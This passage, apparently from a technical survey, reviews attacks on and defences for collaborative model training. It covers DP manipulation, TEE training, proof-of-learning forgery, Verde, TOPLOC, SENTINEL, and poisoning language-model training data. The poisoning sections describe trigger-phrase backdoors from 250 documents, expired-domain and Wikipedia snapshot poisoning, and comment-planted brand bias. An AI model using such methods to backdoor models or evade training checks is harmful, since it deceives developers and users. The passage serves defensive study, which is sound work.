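*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that local noise also gives dishonest contributors more power. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people a sensitive yes-or-no question. To protect their privacy, they use a random device that has them give their true answer 55% of the time and the opposite answer 45% of the time. The surveyor knows these odds and can correct for them, but because honest answers carry so little information, the correction has to magnify small differences tenfold.

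Suppose 100 people whose true answer is no want to raise the result. If they pretend their true answer is yes but still use the device, the estimated share of yes answers rises by 1 percentage point. If they ignore the device and all say yes, it rises by 5.5 points. Surveying more people reduces the random error but not the effect of a given percentage of liars.

Cheu and colleagues proved that every local method in which people report only once has this weakness. For gradients, attackers can do roughly $1/\varepsilon$ times as much damage as they could by lying about their data. The damage is worse when there are many possible answers. For example, when a method with $\varepsilon=1$ estimates how often people type each of 10,000 words, its results become useless once about 1% of users are dishonest. They recommend either checking that people's devices add the noise as prescribed, or using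 cryptography to get the accuracy of a trusted server without one.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, take a middle course based on the same idea as the masks in secure aggregation. Every pair of contributors shares a secret random seed. From it, both generate the same noise, which one adds and the other subtracts. Contributor $i$ sends

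$$\tilde g_i = g_i + \bar v_i + \sum_{j\ne i} v_{ij},\qquad v_{ij}=-v_{ji},$$

where $g_i$ is its size-limited gradient, $\bar v_i$ is a small amount of independent noise and $v_{ij}$ is the noise it shares with contributor $j$. Most of the noise cancels in the sum. Unlike the masks, the noise is of moderate size, so the server can still look for outliers among the noisy updates. It does so by finding the direction in which they vary most and repeatedly reducing the weight of those that lie furthest along it.

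Malicious contributors can fail to subtract their half of the shared noise, so the error grows with their number $f$. Ignoring constants, the error is $(f+1)/n^2$ for $n$ contributors, compared with $1/n^2$ for a trusted server and $1/n$ for local noise. With 100 contributors, 5 of them malicious, this is 6 times the error with a trusted server and about 1/17 of the error with local noise.

Experiments with those numbers gave 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothes, the same as with a trusted server and no attackers. With local noise, it was hard to train a model above 30%. If the malicious contributors gave their seeds to the server, accuracy on digits fell by 8%. However, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 26 to 40 in these experiments, and $e^{26}$ is about 200 billion, so the privacy guarantee hardly limits what someone could learn. The comparison between methods is still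 informative, but these accuracies don't show what is achievable with strong privacy.

The shared seeds also don't remove the need for a server to combine the updates. Allouah and colleagues assume that this server follows the protocol but may try to learn private information from what it receives.

### Protected hardware and Google's keyboard

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a program and its data hidden even from the computer's owner. Before sending anything, an outsider can ask for remote attestation, in which the processor provides signed evidence of which program it is running. This includes a digital fingerprint of the code, so any change would show.

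The Gboard system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, in which phones upload encrypted training data to TEEs, works as follows:

1. Google writes an access policy, which contains the exact training program allowed to use the data and the fingerprints of the software that will run it. The policy goes into a public log, where anyone can read it.
2. The phone checks that the log contains this policy and the software of the key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
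3. The phone encrypts its training data with a key from the key service, ties the data to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the policy.
5. The TEE trains the model, adds noise and releases only the noisy results.

The noise would offer less protection if Google could rerun a round and compare two noisy versions of the same result. The key service therefore records each release. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from any round between 200 and 205, but no earlier. The decryption keys also expire.

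More phones can take part because each one only has to upload its data once. That helps explain how the system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days. The old system, in which phones did the training, used less than a quarter of the available phones, and most of the others never received a task.

Having all the data in advance also lets the program choose when to use each phone's data. In a 5,000-round comparison for an English model, each phone's data appeared in at most 3 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a phone could contribute 8 times, as few as 561 rounds apart. Fewer and more widely spaced appearances reveal less about a person, so the same privacy requires less noise.

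Google then compared English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the test. The privacy budget, a measure of how much the model may reveal about one user, fell from 0.641 to 0.215 zCDP (by the standard conversion, $\varepsilon$ fell from about 8.3 to 4.7 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$). People typed as fast as before and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks, down from two months for the previous model.

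The models are small, with at most 10 million parameters. Larger ones would probably need graphics processors, and only the newest of those support TEEs efficiently, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The same paper found that fine-tuning language models inside an ordinary processor's TEE took 8 to 9 times as long as on a graphics processor. Zero-knowledge proofs would be far slower, since proving that someone trained a 10-million-parameter model with the promised privacy can take more than 1,000 times as much computing as the training.

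### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows which program ran, provided that the manufacturer's hardware is sound and nobody has stolen its keys. The operator still controls the machine and may learn something from side channels, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations, and cite a 2026 study of side channels in this type of machine. They also mention that, even without an attack, Google can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. Hiding which uploads are used would allow a stronger privacy guarantee with the same noise.

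Attestation still doesn't show that the data are genuine, since a phone can encrypt invented text as easily as real messages. But because the attested program computes the gradients, a saboteur can't send an arbitrary update and has to use false training data instead. Differentially private training also limits how much any one phone can change the model.

An organiser could also put a filter inside the TEE, where it could read everyone's data without showing them to anybody. The policy allows any Python program, so this is possible in principle, although Daly and colleagues don't report trying it. A filter that handles one phone's data at a time could stay secret, because the system lets Google load such code privately without weakening the privacy guarantee. A rule that compares data from different phones, as Krum does, would have to be public so that outsiders could check its effect on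 privacy. An attacker could then download the rule and test poisoned data against it.

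## How can a contributor show that it did the assigned work?

Attestation can show which program a machine ran, but only if the machine has the right hardware. Ge and colleagues point out that earlier graphics cards, including the consumer RTX 4090, have no trusted execution environment. Someone who lends such a card to a public training run needs another way to show that the card did the training and didn't send back made-up but plausible numbers.

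An organiser might want to know whether a contributor did the computation as specified and, separately, whether the result is useful. A contributor who copies someone else's good update will pass a test of usefulness without doing any work, and training exactly as instructed will sometimes make the model slightly worse by chance. Loss tests such as BANT measure usefulness. An organiser could check the computation by repeating it, but one with enough computers to repeat everybody's work wouldn't need contributors, so researchers have looked for ways to check a computation without repeating all of it.

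### Logging the training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the contributor keep a log and that a verifier repeat only parts of it:

1. During training, the contributor saves the model's parameters every $k$ steps. It also records its settings, the examples it used in each step and a digital signature of those examples.
2. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
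3. The verifier checks that training started from random parameters, or from a model that has a valid log of its own.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the largest changes between one snapshot and the next, and repeats the $k$ steps behind each of them.
5. If the log gives parameters $W_{t+k}$ and the verifier gets $W'_{t+k}$, it accepts when the distance between them, $d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k})$, is at most a tolerance $\delta$.

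The tolerance is necessary because graphics cards round numbers in slightly different ways, so even an honest repeat doesn't give exactly the same parameters.

Suppose a pass through the data takes 400 steps and the contributor saves a snapshot of the model every 10 steps. If the verifier reruns only the five intervals in which the model changed most, it does 50 steps, an eighth of the work. Storage is a bigger problem. One snapshot of a model the size of *Agora*'s, with 8.6 billion parameters at four bytes each, takes 34 GB, so 40 snapshots take about 1.4 TB.

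Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes because honest training usually moves in small steps, while a forger who skips work has to make a large change at some point. They also argued that a thief who had only the finished model could not forge a log for it with less computing than training requires, because working backwards through training takes at least as much.

### Forged logs

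Another group soon reported forging logs that passed the check with less computation than training, though their method worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the snapshots were. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) then found forgeries that took much less computation still and worked whatever settings the verifier chose. The paper's authors included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning.

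Checking a contributor's training log by repeating its steps has two known weaknesses. A verifier with a fixed tolerance can't tell a small honest change to the model from a small invented one, so it will accept a log made entirely of small invented changes even if it repeats every step. A verifier that always repeats the steps with the largest changes is predictable, so a forger can do the real work for those steps and invent the rest.

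A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the change stopped every forgery known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones, because no theory explains well enough how rounding errors behave during training. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished model could find a valid training path to it with little computation. They found no practical way to do this, but ruling it out would require solving open problems in learning theory.

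### Random checks

Repeating part of the work is still a useful check if the contributor can't predict which part. *Proof-of-Learning*'s successors therefore make the contributor commit to its log before anyone chooses what to check. In *SciCheck* (2026), for example, the trainer publishes a short fingerprint of all its snapshots on a public ledger at the end of each pass through the data. The ledger's next block, which nobody can predict, then determines which stretches of training the verifier will repeat. The trainer keeps the snapshots from those stretches and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one pass plus the stretches already drawn.

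*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also improves the comparison by checking gradients, because later processing can shrink a deviation before it shows up in the parameters. It compares the whole spread of differences, since a single total can hide a large change to a few parameters. It sets the tolerance by measuring how far gradients differ when honest training runs on different graphics cards. Its audits wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training when the training configuration stayed the same.

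They then attacked their own system in several ways. One attacker knew the tolerance and kept every change within it while trying to alter particular predictions. No attack succeeded, even when the provider kept a snapshot only every 2,000 steps. The original proof-of-learning check let some attacks through even with a snapshot at every step. Auditing added 14.3% to the computing needed for training, not counting the honest runs used to set the tolerance. The system assumes that most of the audit committee is honest and that providers put down a deposit they care about losing.

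Random checks are more likely to catch a contributor who fakes more of the work. Suppose auditors repeat 20 stretches out of 1,000. A contributor who faked half of them has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. One who faked 10% escapes 12% of the time, and one who faked 1% escapes 82% of the time.

That is enough to deter someone who cheats to save money, since faking 1% of the work saves 1% of the cost and carries an 18% risk of losing the whole payment. A saboteur is harder to deter because a few malicious stretches may be enough, and they would go undetected about four times out of five.

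Auditors also need the training data to repeat the steps, so a hospital could not let outsiders audit it this way. Ge and colleagues put the auditor inside the trusted execution environment of an ordinary processor. Untrusted graphics cards compute the gradients, and the protected program recomputes a random sample of them and adds the noise for differential privacy. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of language models, far less than training entirely inside the protected processor. Ge and colleagues accept that the audit will miss a few forged steps. In their tests, a trainer who forged fewer than 50 steps, at most about 1% of the run, gained little or nothing. That trainer was trying to get a more accurate model than the privacy noise allows, and they did not test a trainer trying to plant a backdoor.

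### Settling a disagreement between two contributors

Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, needs no tolerance and no sampling. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, give the same job to two or more contributors and bring in a referee only if their answers differ. The referee can be the client who ordered the work, and it needs far less computing power than the job itself. With two contributors and a run of 8,000 steps, the procedure works like this:

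1. Each contributor sends a hash of its result, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the result does. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each contributor sends the hashes of 20 snapshots spread evenly over the run. Both started from the same model, so the referee can find the first snapshot where they disagree. This narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
3. Both contributors repeat those 400 steps and take 20 finer snapshots, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They do it again and reach a single step. Each has now repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run.
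4. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The contributors send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
5. If the contributors disagree about which operation should happen there, the model's specification settles it. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the training data, the agreed snapshot or an earlier operation. If they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, the referee computes that one operation itself.

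The last operation takes the referee roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. An honest contributor wins every dispute because the other contributor must have done something wrong at the first point where they disagree.

The client gets the right result if at least one contributor is honest. This is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority, but it can still fail. If both contributors send the same wrong answer, the client sees no disagreement and accepts it. Someone with many accounts could end up with both copies of the job, and Arun and colleagues also warn about contributors who rent machines from the same data centre. Security therefore depends partly on a good supply of independent contributors. *Verde*, Gensyn's short summary of the system, rejects a list of approved suppliers because it would shut out most people who want to take part.

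### Getting the same answer on every machine

Verde's referee compares hashes, so two honest contributors must produce results that are identical to the last bit. Ordinary software doesn't guarantee this, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of processing units, and different models of card add the pieces in different orders.

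Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order in which a graphics card adds numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps lets the card work on many entries at once but makes it add the terms of each sum in sequence, which leaves part of the card idle. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter version of Llama took 67% longer on a data-centre card with 40 GB of memory and 374% longer on an older card with 16 GB. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter version took 126% longer on a card with 80 GB.

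Two contributors who each take 67% longer use about 3.3 times as much computing as a single ordinary run, which is a lot for a project that exists because computing is expensive. Identical machines can produce matching results with much less overhead, between 1.6% and 8.2% in one test with eight high-end cards of the same type, but volunteers' machines are rarely identical. RepOps, as Arun and colleagues described it, also worked only with 32-bit numbers and one card per contributor, whereas large models usually need 16-bit numbers and many cards.

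### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A contributor can use one to prove that it applied the agreed procedure to the committed data, and anyone can check the proof in less than a second without repeating the training or trusting a committee. But making the proof takes a lot of computation, because it has to cover all the arithmetic in every training step, which includes running the model forwards, working out the gradients backwards and updating the parameters.

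In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to generate a proof for a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 80,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that generating a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it covers.

Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because it changes only a small set of added parameters. The largest language models with a proven training step have about 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA proves one fine-tuning step at that size in about 250 seconds on one data-centre card. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step with a small set of added parameters and 31 seconds with twice as many. Each step's proof is 220 KB. The paper's system can merge the step proofs into a single 4.1 MB proof for the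 whole run, which a laptop checks in 0.18 seconds. But proving 10,000 steps at 17 seconds each takes about 47 hours.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so in *zkLLMPoT* the trainer instead proves the finished model's score on test texts. The trainer first commits to the model and can no longer change it. An auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the score without revealing the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times do not depend on how long the training took.

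This proves that the model is useful, not that the trainer did the work, because a trainer who had stolen the model would pass. It could be a good way to pay for results, since the trainer can't prepare for the test. Proofs of the work itself take more computation as the run gets longer. Even with the method in *Training Witnesses* (2026), which aims to let a verifier check a run with much less computation than repeating it, the verifier's work is expected to grow in proportion to the run's length.

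### The claim that frontier training is provable

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that proofs could cover the training of the largest models. They want to give governments a way to check what AI companies report about their training runs. Earlier analysts had estimated that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new plan avoids most of that cost because it proves only a random sample of the steps:

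1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training procedure, its dataset and the model's starting parameters.
2. During training, the graphics cards hash some of their intermediate results, and devices that an auditor has installed on the network hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The company repeats them and proves in zero knowledge that the results match all the published hashes.

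Without the network devices, a company could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The proof would also cover the rounded arithmetic that graphics cards use, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation of it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly to make the results exactly repeatable. That estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs. They expect a working prototype within about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first.

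The paper presents a design and measures some of its parts, but nobody has run the whole system, so the title overstates what has been shown. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, is more cautious. It proposes repeating sampled computations on machines cut off from any network as the first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

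Even if the plan works, it won't help volunteers much. It doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, and an auditor can install a device in one company's building far more easily than in hundreds of homes.

### Checking text that strangers generate

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, it writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing but little communication, so the work is easy to distribute among untrusted contributors. A dishonest contributor could save money by using a smaller model or less precise arithmetic than the job requires.

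*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a low-overhead way to check that a contributor ran the requested model. As the model generates an answer, the contributor's machine condenses some of the model's internal numbers into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer take about 8 KB, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the numbers themselves. The validator then runs the finished answer through the requested model and compares the resulting fingerprints with the contributor's. This is quick because the model can process the whole answer at once instead of generating it one token at a time.

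Unlike Verde's hashes, these fingerprints allow for small rounding differences, so contributors can use different graphics cards and ordinary software. In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The tests did not include forgeries designed to stay within the allowed differences, the kind of attack that defeated proof-of-learning.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), an account of training a reasoning model this way, reports that validators checked answers up to 100 times faster than contributors wrote them. Validators needed to check only a random sample, because contributors didn't know which answers would be picked and lost rewards for bad ones. A contributor might also run the right model but choose its words dishonestly, so validators separately checked how contributors sampled words and the data they sent.

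### When each contributor holds only some of the layers

When a model is too large for any single contributor's GPU, contributors can use pipeline parallelism. Each group of contributors holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results (activations) to the next stage. Gradients then travel back through the stages. Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum compare complete updates, so they can't check the activations and gradients passed between stages. Errors also spread, because an honest contributor that receives corrupted activations will send out corrupted results.

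Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifier machines between the stages. Doing all the work twice would halve the speed of training, and random checks come too late because some attacks wreck the model within a few steps. The verifiers check instead whether each message looks normal:

1. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest contributors take part. The verifiers keep a running average of the messages from each stage and record how far individual messages usually are from it.
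2. After that, the verifiers measure each new message's distance from the running average in four ways, such as the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
3. They flag a message if its distance is unusual. Suppose the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0. The usual rule allows 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median, so the verifiers would flag anything above 1.6 or below 0.4. They adjust the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.
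4. They ban a contributor after five flags, or at once if a distance is more than 100 times the limit. A contributor that behaves for 100 steps gets one flag removed.
5. When they flag a message, they tell the later stages to ignore the strange results that follow from it, so that honest contributors don't get the blame.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, in 16 stages of eight machines, two of which were malicious in each stage. Without an attack, the model's loss was 3.82 (lower is better). When the attackers sent zeros in place of activations and nothing checked their work, the loss rose to 11.76, about what blind guessing would give. With SENTINEL, which banned all the attackers after about six steps, the loss was 3.81.

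The method never detected attackers who flipped the signs of 1% to 30% of the numbers in their gradients, and the loss ended between 3.94 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that attacks too small to notice do limited harm, and prove that the harm is proportional to the threshold. But a loss 0.17 higher means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average, which I would not ignore in a model that took months to train.

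SENTINEL did less well in larger tests. With a four-billion-parameter model, 176 machines and a mixture of attacks on activations, it found 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the contributors it flagged were attackers. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and attackers who resent old activations, it caught every attacker, but more than 60% of the contributors it flagged were honest. False alarms also rose sharply when more than about 60% of the attackers acted together.

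The method assumes that fewer than half of the contributors in every stage are malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues ensured this in their 128-machine experiment by putting exactly two attackers in each stage. If they had assigned the same 32 attackers to stages at random, the chance that attackers controlled four or more of the eight machines in at least one stage would have been more than 80%. The paper's formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate gives no guarantee for stages this small. With 100 contributors per stage, it allows about a third of them to be malicious.

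### Costs and assumptions compared

| Method | What passing the check shows | Cost | What the organiser must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits by Su and colleagues | The sampled stretches followed the procedure, within a tolerance | 14% more computing | Most of the audit committee, which sees the data |
| Audits in protected hardware by Ge and colleagues | Most gradients followed the procedure | 4% to 15% more time | The processor's manufacturer |
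| Verde, by Arun and colleagues | The whole run followed the procedure exactly | At least two full runs, each slowed by RepOps | At least one of the contributors on the job |
| Zero-knowledge proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every fine-tuning step followed the procedure | 17 seconds or more of proving per step | The cryptography |
| *TOPLOC* | The text came from the right model, prompt and precision | As little as a hundredth of the time it took to write the text | The validators |
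| SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues | The messages look like everyone else's | Light enough for ordinary processors | The verifier machines, the first 1,000 steps and a majority in every stage |

When the contributors are strangers with consumer GPUs, the most practical of these methods are probably random audits for ordinary training and TOPLOC for text generation. Verde gives a stronger guarantee to anyone willing to have the same work done several times.

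A contributor who trains correctly on bad data passes all these checks. If someone at hospital A falsifies its patients' records and then trains as instructed, repeating the training will produce a match and a zero-knowledge proof will be valid. When the organiser supplies the data, repeating the training can at least expose a contributor who used something else. Gauntlet, the payment scheme of the Covenant-72B run, tests whether contributors trained on the data it assigned them. But the assigned data can also be bad. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, poisoned examples planted a backdoor even though every contributor followed the protocol.

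## What changes when people contribute data instead of updates?

Many open projects ask contributors only for data. People write text, upload pictures or vote on answers, and a single organiser does the training. Contributors therefore don't have to prove that they did any computation, and they can't send malicious model updates. The organiser can also inspect any contribution, which a federated server cannot, but nobody has time to read them all. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break.

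### Turning a false update into false data

Avent and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who alters updates is strictly more powerful than one who only supplies bad data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that for some simple models the two attackers can do equal harm.

If the three hospitals train on all their records until the model stops changing, its estimate is the average stay of all the patients. Hospitals B and C have 900 patients who stayed 4,200 days between them. To bring the estimate to 3 days, someone at hospital A could submit a single patient with a stay of −1,497 days, since (4,200 − 1,497)/901 = 3. A simple check would catch that record. But 500 invented patients who went home on the day they arrived would have the same effect, since 4,200/1,400 = 3, and none of those records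 looks odd.

The proof concerns personalised learning, in which each contributor $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and all of them share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,\mathcal{D}_n)+\sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on contributor $n$'s data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between the personal model and the shared one. An attacker can convert false gradients into false data as follows:

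1. It finds a false gradient that, sent round after round, brings the shared model to the attacker's target.
2. It works out which personal model would produce that gradient.
3. It makes up a large dataset by answering many questions the way that personal model would.

An attacker can steer the model with data alone because the system learns faithfully from anyone who supplies enough of it, which is also why honest people would want to join. For linear regression, one data point is enough, though its size must grow with the number of contributors. In a test on handwritten digits, an attacker needed 2,000 crafted images against 60,000 honest ones to make the model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. A penalty based on distance instead of squared distance prevented this kind of attack because it limits each contributor's influence.

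Because of this equivalence, the one-half limit and the errors from disagreement among honest contributors apply to poisoned data as well as to false updates.

Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof requires a bowl-shaped loss and a single correct set of parameters that can be recovered from the data. A neural network has no such set, since swapping two of its neurons changes the parameters but not the output. The proof therefore covers a network only if everything except the last layer is held fixed.

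Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) attacked whole neural networks through their training data in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Their attacker picks a false gradient, then adjusts the pixels of fake images until training on them produces a gradient close to the false one. With plain gradient descent and averaging, fake images making up 1% of the data wrecked a small CIFAR-10 classifier in three runs out of four. When MultiKrum, set to withstand 10%, replaced averaging, a 5% share still did severe damage.

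Sending fake images worked less well than sending false gradients directly. Each image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the network has parameters, so images can't produce many of the gradients an attacker could otherwise send. Against Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step, 1% false gradients reduced the classifier to guessing, while 20% fake images only cut its best accuracy from 67% to about 62% and slowed training. The attacker also has to see the current parameters and craft new images at every step. A member of a federated group might be able to do that, but someone who posts text on the web can't.

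### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker who wants a backdoor may not need to see the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

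An attack using 100 poisoned documents failed, but one using 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

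The guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean, and the limits proved by Allouah and colleagues, all depend on the dishonest share of contributions, and they allow less harm when that share is smaller. Here the share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor worked just as well. So an organiser who can vouch for 99.99% of its data still has no assurance against backdoors, and adding more clean data doesn't help much.

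An imperfect filter can still help. If it catches 70% of poisoned documents, 75 of the 250 remain, which is probably too few for the attack to work. The attacker can compensate by writing about 850, so the filter roughly triples the work. That is worth having, but I doubt it would stop anyone who can automate posting.

Nobody knows whether the finding holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. It also rests on a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier evidence on that is mixed. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

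### How poison gets into a public dataset

Two hundred and fifty documents matter only if someone can get them into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it.

Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses use expired domain names, so anyone can buy the domain and serve a different picture. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Changing 1,000 images in a private copy was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests without poisoning anything. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted.

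Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but model builders train on periodic snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even if someone reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

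Six of the ten datasets now publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each image, and the most popular download tool can check it. This check blocks all swapped pictures, but it also rejects many legitimate ones. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. Three datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper still came without hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that editors can clean it up. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

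Hashes work only if someone saw a good version first. Most text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that nobody has approved. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment left on a stranger's web page would reach a training set:

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
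| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would mainly have to post about 6,300 comments, which a program could do. The estimate comes from a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, some of which would block the program or delete its comments.

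They also trained models on such comments, which praised one brand over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the comments. Smaller models kept more of the bias. This is mildly reassuring about planted opinions, but ordinary fine-tuning may not affect a backdoor.

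### Volunteers who rate one another

A project that asks volunteers for examples can also ask them to check each other's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt. More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages for training chat assistants, along with 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. Models trained on this data did better on standard tests than the models they started from.

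Suppose each message goes to three raters picked at random. Dishonest raters will form a majority on about 0.7% of messages if they make up 5% of all raters, and on about 10% of messages if they make up 20%. Random assignment therefore protects well against a few dishonest raters, provided each has only one account.

Projects often measure the quality of ratings by how far independent raters agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who each approve 90% of messages at random will agree 82% of the time. The usual correction is the kappa statistic,

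$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If those two raters agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

High agreement means raters apply the same standard, which may be the wrong one. Accounts run by one person can agree perfectly. On contested questions, such as which words count as hate speech, low agreement may just mean that people differ, and Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding the outliers then means ignoring minority views. Ratings also do little to catch poisoned examples that read well. An honest volunteer who sees a sensible answer containing a harmless-looking trigger phrase has no reason to rate it low.

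### Records of origin

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that learning systems exposed to strategic users should train only on cryptographically signed data, so that each example provably comes from a known source. They add that a known source can still be dishonest, since real people also want to promote products and opinions.

Signatures also let an organiser who discovers one poisoned example find and remove everything else from the same signer. If the organiser also limits each signer to ten documents, submitting 250 would require 25 identities, so the protection depends on how hard identities are to obtain.

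Most web text has no signature, but an organiser can record how it got onto the page. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the site owner's text, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions. All of these measures would also discard honest comments.

### The filter's owner is the curator

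When there is too much text for people to judge, organisers use software instead. FineWeb-Edu, the collection that *Agora*'s volunteers trained on, is web text that a classifier scored for quality. Whoever builds the classifier and sets the minimum score acts as a curator, because they decide what the model learns from.

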